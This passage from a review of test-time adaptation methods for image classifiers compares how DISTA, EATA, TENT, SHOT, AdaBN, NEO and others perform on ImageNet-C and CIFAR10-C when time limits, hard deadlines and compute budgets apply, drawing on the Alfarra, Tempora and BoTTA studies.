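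It isn't obvious that practice on clean images should help with corrupted ones. To check, Alfarra and colleagues measured the entropy H of the predictions on the corrupted batch before and after the second step:

lookahead = 100 · (1 − H_after / H_before)

A positive value means the step on clean images also made the network more confident about the corrupted ones. They found positive values for Gaussian noise, motion blur and snow, even with a simpler second step that only minimised entropy on the clean images. Higher confidence doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, but the error rates also improved. DISTA's average error is 50.4%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary EATA and 54.0% for EATA with two steps. Adding the clean-image step and the filter to SHOT lowers its error from 59.5% to 52.7%.

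The original network's predictions worked better as targets than the true labels of the clean images, which gave 51.0%. Alfarra and colleagues say this is likely because matching the original network keeps the adapted one stable, while training on labels that the original network got wrong moves it away from the original.

The stored images in the experiment that varied their number came from ImageNet's validation set, which is also the set that ImageNet-C corrupts, so the network trained on clean versions of its test images. This could make DISTA look better than it is, but it probably doesn't account for all of the gain, because storing only 500 of the 50,000 images still gave an error of 51.1%.

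DISTA's advantage over the best earlier method is larger in the continual test, at about 6 points. Alfarra and colleagues report a similar gain when several devices each receive too few images to adapt well alone. The devices adapt separately and average their weights, which helps even if their images are corrupted in different ways. Each device needs its own store of clean images.

The error rates for DISTA above assume that each batch arrives only after the method has finished adapting to the previous one. DISTA's second step roughly doubles the training work per batch, so if batches arrived at the source model's speed, it would adapt to perhaps half as many as EATA. EATA loses 3.6 points when it skips two batches in three, which is more than DISTA's 1.5-point lead in the episodic evaluation. That lead could easily vanish on a fast stream, but it should survive on one slow enough to leave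 time for both steps.

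## What changes when a late batch is lost

A fallback model gives every image a usable prediction, however slow the adaptation method is. But many devices only have room for one model. In an appendix, Alfarra and colleagues repeat the timed test without the fallback model, and every method that can't keep up with the stream does worse than no adaptation.

### Random guesses for missed batches

In this single-model evaluation, random guesses take the fallback model's place. A real system might do better, for instance by repeating its last answer while a camera's view stays the same. Alfarra and colleagues chose random guesses because the shuffled ImageNet images offer no such clues. These are the average error rates for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, next to the earlier results with a fallback model:

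| Method | With fallback model | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| BN | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| AdaBN | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| EATA | 55.6 | 85.3 |
| TENT | 61.6 | 87.0 |
| SHOT | 59.1 | 89.7 |
| SAR | 63.4 | 92.6 |
| TTAC-NQ | 66.5 | 96.5 |

TENT, for example, correctly classifies about 38% of the images in the third of the batches it handles, or about 13% of the whole stream. The source model is only 18% accurate, but it classifies every image.

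More generally, a method's overall accuracy is roughly its accuracy on the batches it serves, a_served, multiplied by its availability α, the share of arriving batches that it serves. If the source model's accuracy is a₀, adaptation pays off only when

a_served > a₀ / α

When the source model's accuracy a₀ is 18% and a method's availability α is one third, the method has to be right on 54% of the samples it processes to match the source model. EATA is right on about 44%. A method whose availability is below a₀ does worse than the source model however well it adapts, because matching it would require an accuracy above 100%.

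All five slow methods beat the source model on noisy images, an exception that doesn't show in the averages. Their error rates range from 89.4% for EATA to 96.6% for TTAC-NQ, against 97.7% for the source model. The rule explains this too, because the source model is right on only 2.3% of the noisy images, so a method that makes predictions for a third of them needs only 7% accuracy on that third to match it. BN and AdaBN still do better than any of the slow methods, with error rates of about 84%.

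### Steps, idling and a one-batch buffer

Sreeram and colleagues based Tempora on this appendix rather than on Alfarra's main test. Besides objecting that the stream's speed depends on the model, they raise three other problems:

- **The fallback model is free.** The main test assumes that a second model can run in parallel at no cost. At the default stream speed the source model already fills the processor's time, so a real fallback would probably need a second processor.
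- **Penalties rise in steps.** If a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds, a method that takes 101 milliseconds and one that takes 199 both miss half the stream. Nearly halving the processing time earns nothing.
- **Methods sit idle.** A method that finishes just after a batch arrives has to wait for the next one, even though it could have started on the batch it just missed.

Alfarra and colleagues raise the first of these objections in their appendix, where they concede that the fallback model may be unfair to methods that keep up, because slow methods can skip batches without much penalty. Their experiments with slower streams partly answer the objection about relative speed, since anyone who knows a camera's frame rate can work out which of those streams it resembles. They justify rounding C up on the grounds that batches arrive at separate moments, but they don't discuss the steps or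 the idling.

Tempora deals with both by keeping the newest batch in a buffer until the method is free. If another batch arrives first, it replaces the one in the buffer. Over a long stream, availability is then the time between arrivals divided by the processing time. TENT takes 97.1 milliseconds per batch on a stream that delivers one every 39.9 milliseconds, so it serves 41% of the batches instead of a third. At this speed, a method that takes k times as long as the source model has to be about k times as accurate to break even.

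The buffer matters most for AdaBN, which takes 41.1 milliseconds per batch and so misses the next arrival by about one millisecond. In Sreeram's simulation without a buffer, AdaBN serves 50.1% of the batches and is idle for about 15 seconds of a 31-second run. The buffer raises its availability to 97.2% and its overall accuracy from 15.9% to 30.8%, which moves it from below the source model to first place. However, batches now wait in the buffer, which increases the average response time from 41 to 61 milliseconds.

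The simulation without a buffer is Sreeram's revision of the protocol, so it doesn't show that Alfarra's published results put AdaBN at a disadvantage. In Alfarra's version, AdaBN had C = 1 and adapted to every batch. Strictly rounding Sreeram's timings would give C = 2, so either AdaBN was no slower than the source model on Alfarra's machine or his team ignored a tiny delay.

The two studies agree closely for slower methods. Sreeram's accuracies without the buffer correspond to error rates of 86.9% for TENT and 92.5% for SAR, compared with 87.0% and 92.6% in Alfarra's appendix. Idling is therefore a serious problem mainly for methods that are slightly too slow to keep up.

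### Three kinds of time limit

Sreeram and colleagues also argue that losing late batches is only one way time can matter. Tempora has three measures, all based on accuracy rather than error rate.

With hard deadlines, a batch that misses its deadline counts as wrong. Sreeram's team leaves it without a prediction, because in many applications a random guess could cause a false alarm. They vary the load from 100% down to 25%. Load is the share of the time between batch arrivals that the source model would need to process a batch.

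With **decaying value**, no batch is lost, but a late answer is worth less. The simulated user submits a new batch as soon as the last predictions arrive. Sreeram's team multiplies the accuracy on each batch by

κ = 1 / (1 + d / (T − λ))

where λ is the time allowed for the source model (39.9 milliseconds), d is the extra wait, and T is the total response time at which an answer loses half its value. TENT predicts before its backward pass, but the user still has to wait for the backward pass on the previous batch. That takes 56 milliseconds and the prediction takes 41, so d is about 57. With T at 50 milliseconds, κ is 0.15, and TENT's accuracy of 42.9% is worth only 6.5%.

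With a **total time budget**, individual delays don't matter. The method may spend a fixed amount of extra time, between 1 and 32 seconds, on a stream that the source model processes in about 31 seconds. Once that time runs out, the model predicts the remaining batches without adapting. Sreeram and colleagues give the example of a drone inspecting crops on a limited battery.

There are 16 settings (five loads, five values of T and six budgets), which give 240 comparisons across the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The main experiment is episodic and uses a ResNet-50, one graphics card, one random seed and each method's default settings. Untuned defaults could easily change the ranking of methods with similar results, but they matter less where a method handles only a fifth of the stream.

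### NEO, DeYO and CMF

Three of the nine methods are newer than those in Alfarra's study. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) corrects only the features that enter the network's last layer. It keeps a running average of these features over all images so far and subtracts that average from the features of each new image before classifying it.

The reasoning comes from a theory of how networks behave late in training. Under its assumptions, including equally common classes, the features of clean images average to zero. A nonzero average on new images measures how far the shift has moved their features. Murphy and colleagues checked this with a vision transformer on images with added Gaussian noise. They compared each noisy image's features with those of its clean original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Subtracting the average raised the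 similarity from −0.44 to 0.49.

NEO needs no backward pass and adds almost no time. Murphy and colleagues report that on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson Orin Nano, it used 63% less inference time and 9% less memory than the methods they compared it with.

DeYO and CMF, both from 2024, do more computation per batch than ETA. DeYO applies ETA's entropy filter, then shuffles patches of each remaining image and predicts again. If the prediction barely changes, the network was probably relying on texture rather than the object's shape, and DeYO leaves that image out of the weight update. CMF trains the network on confident and varied predictions, and also trains it to make matching predictions for each image and an altered copy. It then moves the weights partway back towards the source model to limit drift. ETA takes 2.45 times as long as the source model, DeYO 3.25 times and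 CMF 4.01 times.

### CMF loses its lead

Without a time limit, CMF has the highest average accuracy, at 49.1%. It is the best method on 10 of the 15 corruptions, and DeYO is the best on the other five. CMF is the best in only 29 of the 240 timed comparisons and does worse than the source model in 79. ETA is the best in 103, although it is never the best without a time limit. AdaBN is the best in 55, SHOT-IM in 26, DeYO in 18 and NEO in 9.

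These counts depend on which time limits Sreeram's team chose, and looser limits would have given CMF more wins. It is not very surprising that ETA beats CMF, because ETA is only 0.8 points behind in the untimed test and takes about 60% as long per batch, so even a mild time limit should put it ahead. AdaBN's rise is more surprising, because it starts 17 points behind CMF.

The hard-deadline results show where the order changes. All figures are percentages, averaged over the 15 corruptions:

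| Method | Availability, full load | Accuracy on served batches, full load | Overall, full load | Overall, half load | Overall, quarter load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBN | 97.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| NEO | 100.0 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| ETA | 41.0 | 45.6 | 18.7 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| Source model | 100.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| LAME | 98.8 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| TENT | 41.2 | 40.3 | 16.6 | 34.9 | 42.9 |
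| DeYO | 31.8 | 45.0 | 14.3 | 29.4 | 48.8 |
| SHOT-IM | 33.2 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 27.7 | 42.4 |
| CMF | 25.1 | 46.0 | 11.5 | 23.9 | 48.9 |
| SAR | 20.6 | 37.6 | 7.8 | 16.6 | 35.5 |

At full load, ETA is far more accurate than AdaBN on the batches it serves, but it serves fewer than half as many. To match AdaBN overall, ETA would need 75% accuracy on the batches it serves, and SAR would need 149.5%, which is impossible. ETA is ahead by the time the load falls to 50%. At 25% load, which is still the output of 13 video cameras on that card, CMF narrowly regains first place.

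When late answers lose value, AdaBN leads ETA by 28.4% to 7.2% at T = 50 milliseconds. That threshold is very strict, because an answer loses half its value after a ten-millisecond delay. It might suit an automated system, but hardly a person waiting for an app to tag photos, the example Sreeram and colleagues use. ETA overtakes AdaBN by T = 200 milliseconds and still leads CMF at T = 1 second, by 45.6% to 43.7%.

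AdaBN does worse than the source model in 17 of the 240 comparisons, so it isn't a safe default for every shift. Of those 17, 16 are on defocus blur, where AdaBN lowers accuracy even with unlimited time. NEO never does worse than the source model in these comparisons, but its gains are smaller.

A better source model makes slow adaptation harder to justify. Sreeram's team repeated the tests on a vision transformer that averages 55.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C without adaptation. At full load, none of the weight-updating methods serves more than half the batches, so on average none could beat the source model even if every prediction it served were correct. SPA, a 2025 method, has the highest untimed average accuracy, 70.1%, but it serves only 18.2% of the batches, so its average falls to 12.2%. AdaBN can't run on this network, which has no batch-normalisation layers. NEO can run on it and wins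 81 of 225 comparisons, although it never comes first in the untimed test.

### Freezing a half-adapted network

The results are strangest at the smallest time budgets. With a one-second budget, most weight-updating methods adapt the ResNet-50 to between 7 and 18 of the 781 batches, and the model stays frozen for the rest. After that, five of the six methods have an accuracy of 0.1%, the same as random guessing, while SHOT-IM has an accuracy of 32.2%.

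Sreeram and colleagues trace this to the normalisation statistics. The five methods discard the values stored from training and compute new ones from each batch. Once the network freezes, it relies on a running average of those new values, which is still unreliable after so few batches. SHOT-IM keeps the stored values and updates them, so it always has a usable estimate.

An ablation that swapped this one feature between methods supports the explanation. When ETA kept the stored statistics, its accuracy rose from 0.5% to 22.7% on impulse noise and from 1.6% to 66.5% on brightness. When SHOT-IM discarded them and trained only the normalisation layers, its accuracy fell from 19.8% to 0.5% on impulse noise and from 65.7% to 1.6% on brightness.

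The collapse is weak evidence about what the methods had learned, though Sreeram's team calls it harmful adaptation. A frozen network could also keep computing statistics from each batch, as TENT's fallback model in Alfarra's test probably did. Judging by AdaBN's timings, that would add less than a second over the whole stream. The choice of statistics also affects the rankings, because all 26 of SHOT-IM's wins come from the budget tests, mostly at one or two seconds. With the stored statistics, ETA beats SHOT-IM on all four corruptions in the ablation. Still, anyone who adapts a network briefly and then freezes it in the standard way risks this collapse.

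### Adapting on small devices

In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) argue that phones and other small devices should work in roughly this way, collecting images, adapting when they have resources to spare, and using the frozen model until the next opportunity. They tested this mainly on CIFAR10-C, with a small residual network that correctly classified 26.9% of images with Gaussian noise.

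Adapting with SHOT raised that to about 47% with 256 images and about 74% with 8,192. TENT and SAR brought no improvement with 512 images or fewer. Danilowski and colleagues credit SHOT's relabelling step, but they also froze the normalisation statistics, so the problem Sreeram's team found may explain part of the difference.

SHOT works well even when the images it adapts to come from few classes. After adapting to images from only two of the ten classes, the network correctly classified 57.4% of images from all ten. But when the collected images had several different corruptions, as a phone's pictures might after use in rain, fog and dim rooms, no method improved much on the source model, and SHOT often did worse.

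On a Raspberry Pi 4B, SHOT's peak memory use was 8% higher than without adaptation. That seems modest, although Danilowski and colleagues describe SHOT's memory consumption as high, and time is probably the bigger obstacle. Sreeram's team ran a ResNet-18 on the newer Raspberry Pi 5 and on a graphics card. TENT's learning step took 2.7 times as long as a prediction on the Raspberry Pi, but about the same time as a prediction on the card. At full load, TENT served 30% of the batches on the Raspberry Pi and 52% on the card. AdaBN served all of them on both, with 77.2% accuracy.
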